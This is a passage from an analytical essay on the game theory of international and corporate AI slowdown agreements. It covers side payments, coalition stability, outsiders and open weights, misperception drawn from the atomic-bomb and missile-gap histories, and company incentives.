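Money is simpler to transfer than knowledge, but the leader may have less reason to keep paying. In a version of Stafford and Trager's model with cash payments, the laggard stops its research and receives no technology, so it falls further behind. As the gap grows, the leader has less to fear from a race and will pay less to prevent one. If it will eventually pay nothing, the laggard does better to start racing shortly before that point, and the deal can unravel from the end, like an agreement with a known last round.

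Paying a laggard to stop racing is most likely to fail when discoveries come quickly, because the laggard can then predict when the payments will stop. If discoveries are rare, the payments may last long enough that the laggard is content to accept them. A single large payment at the start doesn't solve the problem, since the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to remain a threat. In some cases, though, cash works and sharing knowledge doesn't.

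A mutual freeze has the same advantage while it lasts, because the leader isn't getting further ahead. But once development restarts, a leader with far more compute could soon be so far ahead that it would have no reason to honour a promise to share the resulting profits or medical advances.

The timing of a benefit also affects whether it deters cheating. Suppose the leader in Gan's example expects 55% of control and offers the follower a benefit that each of them values at 0.18, as much as five percentage points of control.

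| When the follower receives the benefit | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| Never | 10.8 |
| In advance | 9.3 |
| During the pause, unless inspectors catch it cheating | 12.5 |
| At the end, only if it has complied | 18.3 |

Paying the follower in advance makes the agreement end sooner, because the follower keeps the benefit even if it cheats, while the leader gains less from cooperating and will pay for less monitoring. Paying at the end restores almost all of the time lost to the unequal shares, but the follower then has to trust the leader when the leader needs the follower least. A third country could hold money or chips until the end if both sides would accept its judgement of who had complied. Access to future AI systems would be harder to hold this way, because the leader would still control them.

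## The number of participants and the countries that stay out

Two countries that agree on terms still have to worry about others, because each additional developer could cause an accident, and a country that never signs can catch up with or overtake the signatories without breaking any commitment. For now, few countries can build frontier AI. Gan notes that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake, and a pause between the United States and China would meet both conditions.

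### How extra racers add to the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The larger µ is, the more winning depends on capability rather than on reducing safety.

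A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. But it would have won one race in n anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when s = µ/(en), so doubling the number of teams halves the safety level. (If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose total safety.)

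If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks to compensate. If every team knows the capabilities of all the others, the leading team gives up just enough safety to make it pointless for the runner-up to compete, so the danger is greater when the top two teams are close in capability. The table shows the results of the formulas for all three cases with µ set to 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
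|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they make it safer when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. The winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks. With µ (the importance of capability) at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3.0% to 1.3%.

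The result on information raises a concern about agreements that rely on inspection, because inspectors may reveal how far each side has got. But the result applies to teams that are already racing, so it would matter if an agreement collapsed and left everyone knowing that the race was close.

In the model, teams choose their safety level once, feel the same enmity towards every rival and never copy each other. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that others could add uncertain information, unequal enmity and a race that unfolds over time. The model also gives teams no option to stop, which is its most important omission for a slowdown agreement.

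Suppose the five teams with enmity of 0.5 can also choose whether to race. They decide before anyone learns the capabilities, which then become public. If all five race, each can expect a payoff of 0.33. If three drop out, the chance of disaster falls from 45% to 23%. Each of those three can then expect 0.39, so all three gain by stopping, while the two that keep racing can expect 0.58 each. But if one of the three goes back to the race while the other two stay out, it can expect 0.46, even though the chance of disaster rises to 32%.

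### Barrett's two tests

The economist Scott Barrett studied the same temptation in environmental treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), starting from the fact that no third party can enforce them. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) sets out two tests from Barrett's work. A treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. The members choose whatever is best for them as a group, and choose again if the membership changes.

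Suppose there are ten identical countries. Each country that restrains itself loses 2.5 but gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. A country acting alone would have a net loss of 1.5, and two acting together would have a net loss of 0.5 each, so groups that small don't restrain themselves.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
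| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 30 |
| 7 | 4.5 | 7 | 52.5 |
| 10 | 7.5 | – | 75 |

A coalition of three is stable. If one member left, the other two would give up and the leaver would get 0 instead of 0.5. If a fourth country joined, it would get 1.5 instead of the 3 it gets by staying out. A coalition of four is unstable because the other three would carry on after a member left, and the leaver would go from 1.5 to 3. The same is true of every larger coalition, so the ten countries get 22.5 in total when they could have had 75.

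In this example, the stable size is the smallest group that finds restraint worthwhile. If restraint cost 7.5 instead of 2.5, that group would have eight members, but the total gain would be only 20 out of a possible 25. The coalition would be large only because there is little to gain from it. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, used a linear prisoner's dilemma of this kind and found that, depending on the problem, full cooperation can be unsustainable with three countries or sustainable with 200.

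The FAO gives another ten-country example, in which costs rise with effort and every country makes a little effort even without a treaty. The stable treaty again has three members, who achieve only 12% of the possible gain. When there are many countries, one defection hurts each of the others only slightly, so they will cut back only slightly in response, which is too little to deter anyone.

These results depend on the countries being alike, and in AI they are not. Suppose that either of two leading countries would still give up 2.5 by restraining itself, but that its restraint would give every country, itself included, a benefit of 2. Each of the two would then gain 1.5 from a joint agreement and nothing if either left. They could keep the agreement going even if the other eight countries did not restrain themselves. The two might resent this, but they would have no reason to quit unless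 one of the eight began to catch up.

### Whether one outsider can undo the agreement

Cuts in carbon emissions add up, so a treaty that covers half the world's emissions can achieve roughly half as much as one that covers them all. Eradicating a disease, by contrast, is what economists call a weakest-link problem, because one country where the disease survives can reinfect the rest.

Free riding is less of a problem in a weakest-link case. Suppose the ten countries each get a benefit of 10 if all restrain themselves, and nothing otherwise. Each then gets 7.5 after costs, and a country that left would lose all of it, so full participation is stable. But a single country that refuses, perhaps because restraint would cost it more than 10, can ruin the agreement for the other nine, and a country could also demand a lot in return for joining. With AI, a country that left might also gain something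 by going ahead. If it valued the lead at more than 7.5, it would leave even though its departure destroyed the benefits of restraint.

Whether AI restraint resembles emissions cuts or disease eradication depends partly on how long it has to last. Suppose each outsider has an independent 5% chance per year of building a system that causes a global disaster. With ten outsiders, the chance of disaster within a year is about 40%, and persuading eight of them to join lowers it to about 10%. But over ten years, the remaining two bring the chance to about 64%. Partial participation can therefore be very useful for a short slowdown, but much less useful for one meant to last decades.

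In November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They conclude that a halt must cover every country. This is true of the halt they want, which could last decades, but a two-year agreement between the United States and China could still be worthwhile, provided both countries used the time for safety research. Plan A's five-year pause would probably also need to restrain countries outside it.

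These estimates are for how soon outsiders would reach the level where the leaders stopped. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long it would take anyone to get from there to superintelligence.

### What outsiders could build

According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), no middle power can match American or Chinese AI capabilities by itself. Chips are one obstacle, since even a country with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about eight years for a training run of 10^27 operations.

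Better algorithms would shorten this. If the operations needed for a given result halved every year, the country could wait two and a half years, start a smaller run and have an equally capable model about four years from now, without buying more chips. But if the signatories had stopped their own research, outsiders would have to discover more of these algorithms themselves, and progress would probably be slower.

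Open weights give outsiders a much quicker route to advanced AI. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and no treaty can undo that. An outsider can then skip the expensive training run and start with post-training, which needs far fewer chips. Because the best open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, outsiders would already have models close to the frontier when a slowdown began.

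Passing the frontier would be harder than reaching it, because an outsider that had relied on other people's models would have nothing left to copy and few chips for its own research. The signatories could also help outsiders by accident if their agreement limited training but not publication. A member could then release every model it was still allowed to build, and outsiders would get each advance without having to develop it. A limit on publishing weights would prevent this, but it would hurt universities and small companies that depend on open models.

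Governments have been reluctant to go that far. The Paris Call, a declaration that several governments and AI companies signed in November 2026, mentions abliteration, a way of editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. In Government.nl's text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers acknowledge the risk of people removing safeguards and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open-weight development, but they don't promise to withhold any model.

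### Clauses that wait for enough members

Many treaties take effect only after a minimum number of countries ratify them. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* notes that these minimum participation clauses are particularly common where the incentive to free ride is strong. The clauses also reassure countries that doubt whether others will join, a problem *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) examines.

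In the ten-country example, a clause could require all ten to join before the agreement took effect. A country that refused would then get 0 instead of 7.5, so all ten would sign if they believed the clause would be enforced. But if one country refused, the other nine could drop the clause and go ahead on their own. They would get 6.5 each and the holdout would get 9, so a country that expected this would refuse to sign.

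A strict participation clause can also prevent an agreement from taking effect. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests has never entered into force because it requires ratification by 44 named states, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. An AI agreement would need a threshold based on more than the number of signatures, since fifty countries without large data centres would matter less than China alone. It could require the participation of the two leading powers, the main chip-making countries and some minimum share of the world's compute.

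### Trade measures and the supply of chips

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, took effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption of them had ratified it. Members then had to penalize countries that stayed out by ending trade with them in the chemicals and some products containing them. Poorer members had ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

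*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) finds that linking trade to a shared goal produces, at best, a coordination game. In the ten-country example, trade with each other country is worth 0.5, and members trade only with members. If seven countries have joined, an eighth gets 3.5 by staying out and 4.5 by joining. If only five have joined, a sixth gets 2.5 by staying out and 1.5 by joining. Countries therefore want to join only if the coalition is already large. For a coalition of three, the policy would not be worth it, because each member would lose 3.5 in trade to protect a gain of 0.5.

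Trade measures may work better for AI than these numbers suggest, because a few countries control the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Refusing to sell chips to a country outside an agreement would both punish it and make it less dangerous. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would aim export controls mainly at non-members, backed by sanctions and visa bans. Members would be offered security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. That access could attract a country that wants AI only for its hospitals and factories.

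If all this failed, they would let members disrupt the outsider's project. This is harder to justify than action against a member that cheats, because the outsider has broken no promise. If the outsider had nuclear weapons, disruption could also be as risky as sabotage between the great powers.

The Montreal comparison has limits. Chemical companies developed substitutes for the banned products, so countries gave up little by joining, whereas a more capable AI model has no obvious substitute. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would all need to help enforce a chip ban. Countries outside the agreement would also keep the chips they had already bought, might rent more abroad and would have a stronger reason to build their own factories. A ban is therefore better at delaying these countries than at stopping them for good.

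Washington and Beijing would also have to use their influence over other countries for a common purpose, but they now compete for that influence. In August 2026, the United States was preparing to tell dozens of countries that it would exclude them from its AI coalition if they also joined China's framework, according to AsiaOne's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026). Two rival blocs could each agree to slow down, but a country that fell out with one might get chips from the other.

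### Middle powers as a third racer or as members

A memo published by Uppsala University (2026) proposes that middle powers pool their compute, energy, talent and data to build competitive frontier AI models together. It argues that otherwise they must either depend on foreign AI, which its owners could restrict or withhold, or limit their use of AI, which could leave them irreversibly behind.

If such a partnership succeeded, it would add a team to the race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with µ at 2, enmity at 1 and everyone's capability known, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 53%. One joint project is still safer than several national ones, and Armstrong and colleagues consider merging teams the most helpful way to reduce the number of competitors. The United States and China would also find it easier to negotiate with one partnership than with a dozen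 governments.

The memo's argument also suggests what might persuade these countries not to build a frontier model. If they want one mainly because they fear losing access to others' models, a slowdown agreement could guarantee that access. They would have to believe the guarantee, which might be easier if they had leverage of their own, such as control over the machines and materials that chip factories need.

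### The Paris Call and its absentees

The Paris Call shows how many parties will sign when the commitments are light. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed it, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Government.nl's list, published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and leaves out one company, Sakana AI.

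The signatories promised to work on common methods for evaluating models, publish findings that are not sensitive, and share information about serious incidents. Developers also promised to have ways of shutting down their models, even during training and internal use. They would need these to carry out a pause, but the text does not specify when they should use them. It also sets no limit on how capable a model may become, so a signatory could comply with every clause without slowing down.

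The United States and China did not sign the declaration, although Bessent took part in the discussions. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists Google and Meta as absent and reports a French safety group's complaint that the declaration is too weak. Most of the governments that signed have little frontier development to restrain. As a slowdown agreement, the declaration would fail on participation alone, because the countries whose restraint matters most did not sign.

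In September, leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Two days later, at a UN Security Council meeting, Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Hardly any government would lose by signing such a ban, so nearly all of them might sign. Their signatures would therefore be weak evidence that they would also accept a limit on training.

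## Misjudging how far a rival has got

Two countries can both want a slowdown and still end up racing because one misjudges the other. In a stag hunt, where each country prefers to slow down if the other does, a country that wrongly thinks its rival is racing will race, and the rival then has good reason to do the same.

### How confident a country must be

In the stag-hunt version of Gan's payoffs, C is 2.5, T is 2.3, R is 1.0 and S is 0.42. Let q be the chance, in one country's judgement, that its rival will comply. The country can expect qC + (1 − q)S if it complies and qT + (1 − q)R if it races. Complying is at least as good when

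q ≥ (R − S)/((C − T) + (R − S)) = 0.58/0.78, or about 74%.

The country loses 0.58 if it complies while its rival races, but only 0.2 if it races while its rival complies, so it should comply only if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to comply too. How confident it must be also depends on how dangerous it thinks a lone breakout would be. The threshold rises to 85% if it puts that risk at 36% instead of 38%, and falls to 67% if it puts the risk at 40%.

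Suppose both countries really have these payoffs, but each sees a 30% chance that the other has the baseline payoffs and will race whatever happens. Neither can be more than 70% confident that the other will hold back, so both race. Smaller doubts can add up to the same result. Country A might see only a 20% chance that B has the baseline payoffs, and a 10% chance that B will race out of fear if it doesn't have them. A is then 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, confident that B will hold back, so A still races.

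*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) distinguishes three sources of conflict. Mistrust is doubt about a rival's aims or abilities, misperception is an imperfect view of its actions, and misunderstanding is uncertainty about what it believes. Inspections mainly reduce misperception and do less about a rival's private fears.

Companies could face the same problem. In the model from *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high enough risk of disaster want to stop only if their rivals stop. When they can't see clearly whether rivals have stopped, they enter a war of attrition, where each keeps going in the hope that the others will quit first.

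A planner who looks only at worst outcomes will always race here, because the worst outcome is 1.0 for racing and 0.42 for complying. This amounts to setting q at zero, and inspectors can't raise q because they can never rule out every hiding place.

### How precautions confirm a rival's fears

A country that doubts its rival will probably take precautions that can alarm the rival. *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) examines how steps that make one state safer tend to make others less safe. In an AI slowdown, a country might keep spare chips ready in case its rival cheats, but it could also use them to cheat.

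Suppose B is 80% confident that A means to comply. B thinks a country that means to comply would build a reserve of chips half the time, as insurance, while a cheat would always build one. When B discovers A's reserve, B's confidence falls to 67%, below the threshold. B gets ready to race, and A concludes that it was right to build the reserve.

Jervis's 1976 book on misperception adds a psychological reason for such spirals. Leaders know their own precautions are defensive and tend to assume the rival knows it too. They therefore read the rival's reaction as aggression, when it may be a response to those precautions. The NonZero Newsletter describes how each side's defensive build-up gives the other a reason for its own.

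Jervis also says that states are more likely to cooperate when being exploited does them little harm, exploiting others gains them little, mutual cooperation benefits them greatly and mutual conflict harms them badly. Each of these conditions lowers the threshold in the formula above. Cooperation is also more likely when precautions can't be used for attack. A country can protect its power grid from hackers without alarming its rivals, but they can't tell what its spare training chips are for.

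Not every rivalry comes from misunderstanding, however. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls being stunned to find that Jervis did not think the security dilemma had caused the Cold War. If two governments want incompatible things, learning more about each other's aims may only confirm that they are right to worry.

### The German atomic bomb

In June 1942, the physicist Arthur Compton wrote to Vannevar Bush, a senior American science official, that he did not see how the United States could catch up with Germany's work on an atomic bomb unless the Germans had missed something or military action delayed them. American scientists put the German lead at between six months and three years, according to *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), a history of American atomic intelligence. That same month, Germany's uranium committee decided that separating uranium isotopes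 was too difficult in wartime and turned to reactors for powering ships.

The American fear was reasonable given the evidence available. Germany had captured Europe's most productive uranium mine and its only working plant for heavy water, a material useful in reactors. Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, had turned down several American jobs in 1939 and returned to Germany. But these facts showed only what Germany might be able to do. Some of the other evidence was rumour, such as a third-hand report from 1941 that the Germans had achieved a chain reaction.

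Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, conclude that Germany never started a bomb programme. Germany spent about 10 million marks on nuclear research, while the Manhattan Project cost $2 billion. They reckon that a mark burdened Germany's economy about as much as a dollar burdened America's, so the American effort was roughly 200 times as large. They think Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs if it had begun an aggressive project by about mid-1940.

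The Americans corrected their mistake by reaching the people and papers involved. The Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, followed the Allied armies into Europe. In Paris in August 1944, the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie told the team he thought the Germans had made little progress. Documents the team found in Strasbourg in November confirmed this, eight months before the first American test, according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. British scientists had reached the same conclusion by the summer of 1943, but the Americans did not accept it, according to a 1994 opinion article from the Federation of American Scientists.

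The Manhattan Project continued anyway. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein, who says the project's goal gradually shifted from a deterrent to a first-strike weapon. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. The countries were at war, so there was no agreement to lose, but the false estimate helped start a programme that continued after the estimate was known to be wrong.

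### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile and launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies predicted a rapid build-up of Soviet missiles, and politicians warned of a "missile gap". The agencies' forecasts appear in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) and in records published by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

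| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM strength | Period it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 possible | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers | Mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers | Mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | September 1961 |

Even the last estimate was somewhat high. The Soviet Union had deployed only two ICBMs by the end of 1960, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The United States never had fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

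Analysts could follow Soviet test launches but could not see most of the country. They decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean there was none. That is right if nobody has looked, but a search that finds nothing should make a hidden force seem less likely. Suppose a country starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that its rival is hiding something. If it searches half of the possible sites and finds nothing, it should be 67% confident that nothing is hidden. In the stag hunt, it would need to search about two-thirds of the sites to become confident enough to comply. Both figures assume that the rival doesn't know where the country will look.

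Forecasters also confused what the Soviet Union could build with what it probably would build. Until January 1960, the Defense Department gave Congress figures for theoretical Soviet capability, which people compared with actual American plans. British analysts had much the same evidence and made better forecasts of Soviet ICBMs, though not of shorter-range missiles. This suggests that forecasters' assumptions mattered as well as the lack of evidence.

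Several groups benefited from high estimates of Soviet missile numbers. The US Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, expected the Soviets to have 200 intercontinental ballistic missiles by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected 50, according to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). Democrats, including John F. Kennedy, used the alleged missile gap against the Republican administration in the 1960 election. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that the important thing was for Americans to believe in Soviet power. The Arms Control Association cautions that it is hard to know whether the Air Force and the Democrats deliberately inflated the threat.

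Satellites did much to correct the error. The Corona spy satellite flew its first successful mission in August 1960, but definitive proof came only in late 1961, according to Day's *Of myths and missiles*. The September 1961 estimate, published by the Office of the Historian as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), reports good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBM sites were most likely. Many suspected sites turned out to have no missiles. The Air Force still disagreed, putting the current Soviet force at about 50 launchers and expecting 250 by mid-1963, while the other agencies expected 75 to 125.

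By then, the American build-up was under way, and Khrushchev's bluff, which was meant to hide American superiority, had partly provoked it. The United States had 40 ICBMs to the Soviet Union's four in 1961, and more than 1,000 by 1965, according to Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*.

### When better information adds to the danger

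Better information would have helped in both cases, but Emery-Xu and colleagues show that it can also make a race more dangerous. They extend the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, in which competitors give up safety to improve their chances of winning.

In that model, the team with the highest capability minus safety always wins. Here there are two states, and luck also matters. If one state leads by k on that measure, its chance of winning is

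1/(1 + e^(−mk)),

where m measures how decisive a lead is. A state that is level with its rival and cuts its safety by 0.1 raises its chance of winning from 50% to 52% if m is 1, and to 65% if m is 6. The temptation to take risks is therefore much stronger in a decisive race.

When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart. The laggard then has little chance of winning, and the leader can be careful. If they find that they are close, both cut safety to get ahead. When m is low, cutting safety gains little even in a close race, so openness lowers the risk on average. When m is high and the states are hostile enough, openness can raise the risk. In one example, openness goes from lowering the risk to raising it when m is about 6.

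The extra danger from openness can be small. In the same example, if luck plays no part, the formulas give about a 49% risk of disaster whether or not each state knows the other's capability.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with three historical cases. The United States raced to build missiles because it thought it was far behind. Sputnik set off a space race by revealing that the two sides were close. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without provoking a race. These cases fit the model but don't test it, since many other things differed between them. The model also doesn't allow for mistakes like the one the United States made about Soviet missiles, because its states may be uncertain but are never wrong about the odds.

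This is a reason for countries in a slowdown agreement to share proof of compliance more freely than details of capability. A country can show that its chips are doing permitted work without revealing how good its best model is. This probably matters more as AI gets closer to automating AI research, because a small lead may then be more decisive.

### What the United States and China believe now

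Public estimates of the American lead mostly compare models that outsiders can use. Suppose the measured gap is four months. If American companies hold new models back for three months and Chinese companies release theirs at once, the true gap is seven months. If only the Chinese companies hold models back for three months, it is one month. Neither government can be sure which case is closer to the truth, because developers keep their internal models secret.

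Secrecy also makes releases more surprising. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the American chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Many Americans took the release as a sign that China had nearly caught up. Amodei argued that DeepSeek's low costs were roughly in line with earlier trends. Anthropic's Mythos Preview may have looked just as sudden from Beijing, since it represented about six months of normal progress in two months.

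Estimates of a rival's capability don't show what it intends, and observers disagree about whether China's government is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all. In 2017 the government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to a kind of AI whose Chinese name can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". The heads of some Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. In 2024 a US congressional commission proposed an American Manhattan Project for AGI and treated China as a serious competitor, but critics said its report offered little evidence of a Chinese government programme.

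Much of Beijing's published AI policy is about using the technology. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. This fits a government that cares more about economic growth than superintelligence, but it could also fit one that would race if it had the chips. China's restraint under American export controls is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave without them.

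Chinese officials have their own reasons for suspicion, including American chip controls and Bessent's remarks about keeping the lead. The United States has no public government project to build superintelligence, but Beijing might doubt that American companies are independent of Washington, especially when they help US intelligence agencies. Jervis noted that governments tend to see a rival as more centralised and coordinated than it is.

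Some critics therefore think the race is largely a narrative, with each side treating the other's preparations as evidence for it. AI Prospects' *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that what one country considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to another. As with the missile gap, some people who describe the threat benefit from it. American developers can use it to argue against regulation or for tighter chip controls, and Chinese developers can cite American progress when asking for state support. Supporters of a slowdown, by contrast, have an incentive to play down China's ambitions.

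The narrative explanation seems stronger for China's intentions than for its capabilities. Chinese companies are building models close behind the frontier, whatever their government plans to do with them. These companies could also quickly become part of a state programme if Beijing changed its mind.

### Whether underestimating a rival is the worse mistake

American experts thought the Soviet Union would probably not have an atomic bomb before 1953, but it tested one in 1949. Houghton blames scattered intelligence work and estimates that rested mainly on speculation about what the Soviet Union could do. The United States could absorb that surprise because it already had nuclear weapons. A country that underestimated a rival's secret AI programme might not recover if the rival gained a decisive advantage.

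In the stag-hunt example, a side loses nearly three times as much by complying while its rival races as by racing while its rival complies. The 74% threshold already accounts for this difference, so adding a safety margin would count the same danger twice.

The threshold also assumes that the rival would not notice a country racing in time to respond. If the rival would respond, racing yields only 1.0 whatever the rival had intended, and complying is better when q is at least (R − S)/(C − S), or 28%. A government that is 50% confident should keep complying if its rival would notice and respond, but not if it could race unseen. So monitoring can keep a nervous government complying by reducing what it would gain from racing first, even before that government learns anything new about its rival.

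Evidence helps most when both sides see it. Suppose both countries are 70% confident and therefore racing. If shared evidence raised both to 75%, each would be willing to comply, and their payoffs could rise from 1.0 to 2.5. If only one country saw the evidence, it would comply alone and get a payoff of 0.42. Acemoglu and Wolitzky similarly find that public misperceptions eventually give way to cooperation, while private ones lead to conflict.

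## Slowdown agreements between AI companies

Unlike rival great powers, rival companies can have a government enforce their agreement. But a company can also lose more by slowing down, because its customers, investors and staff can all leave for a competitor.

### What restraint costs a company

The leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that is three months ahead and delays its next model by six weeks gives up half its lead. It may also lose customers and some of the revenue that would fund the following model.

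Companies also face pressure from investors, because their valuations assume fast growth and a company that promised to slow down might raise less. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that in September OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, while warning that its technology could threaten humanity's existence. OpenAI postponed its public offering, while Anthropic went ahead with its own. Altman argued that OpenAI could do its safety work better as a private company.

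However, investors don't seem to punish every delay. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on 30 November, when Amodei announced that the company was holding back some of its work. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and some buyers may have hoped that the rules Amodei proposed would protect Anthropic from competitors.

Hiring can encourage or discourage a slowdown, because some researchers would leave a company that stopped frontier work, while others prefer a cautious employer. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", though his evidence is his own experience of recruiting.

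A company also bears only a small part of the harm it could cause. If a company worth $1 trillion caused a disaster costing $50 trillion, its shareholders could lose at most 2% of the total. Its financial incentives are therefore like those of the government that doubts the danger, even if its leaders fear for themselves and their families.

A government can correct this with penalties. If breaking a limit would earn a company $10 billion and inspectors had a 50% chance of catching it, a fine of more than $20 billion would remove the incentive, provided the company could pay. Governments can also stop a product. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that the Trump administration had forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Both actions restricted access to finished models,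 which does little to slow training.

### When caution spreads among competitors

Evolutionary game theory studies what happens when players copy whatever has worked for others. *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, a 2019 research agenda by Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, applies it to a race in which each team either follows safety precautions, which take time and money, or ignores them.

A simplified example shows when caution would spread. Two companies compete for a prize worth 100. A careful company needs 24 months to finish and a careless one needs 16, but a careless winner has a probability p of causing a disaster that destroys the prize. If both finish together, they split the prize. Each company judges a strategy by how much the strategy earns per year.

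Two careful companies earn 25 a year each, while two careless ones each earn 37.5 × (1 − p), so both do better by being careful if p is above 33%. But a careless company that meets a careful one takes the whole prize, worth 75 × (1 − p) a year. If half of its possible rivals are careful, a careful company earns 12.5 a year on average and a careless one earns 56.25 × (1 − p), so being careful earns more only if p is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, all the companies would earn more if they were all careful, but carelessness tends to spread.

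Below 33%, a rule forcing both companies to be careful would leave them both worse off. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes letting developers choose between going their own way and signing a binding agreement, with penalties for those who sign and then cheat. The paper finds that this leads to socially beneficial outcomes in every scenario it considers for a short race.

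In the example, suppose companies that sign are careful only if their rival has also signed. If p is 50%, two signatories earn 25 a year each and two careless companies earn 18.75 each, so both want to sign. A signatory that cheated would earn 37.5, but if the penalty delayed it by eight months, it would only tie and earn 12.5. If p is 20%, two careless companies earn 30 each, so neither signs.

The example counts only the companies' payoffs. Since a serious AI disaster would mostly harm people outside those companies, a mandatory rule could be worthwhile even when no company would agree to one voluntarily.

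Voluntary commitments also work only if the penalties for breaking them are effective. Han and colleagues suggest in their agenda that developers could refuse to share knowledge with a cheat or damage its reputation so that it struggles to recruit. An institution could also exclude the cheat from shared research, as in Young's proposed consortium. Earlier evolutionary models suggest that penalties should grow with the offence and should reduce the target's payoff much more than the punisher's. An efficient policy in those models is to reward cooperation at first and switch to punishment once enough players cooperate. This takes few resources because there are few cooperators to reward early on and few cheats left to punish later.

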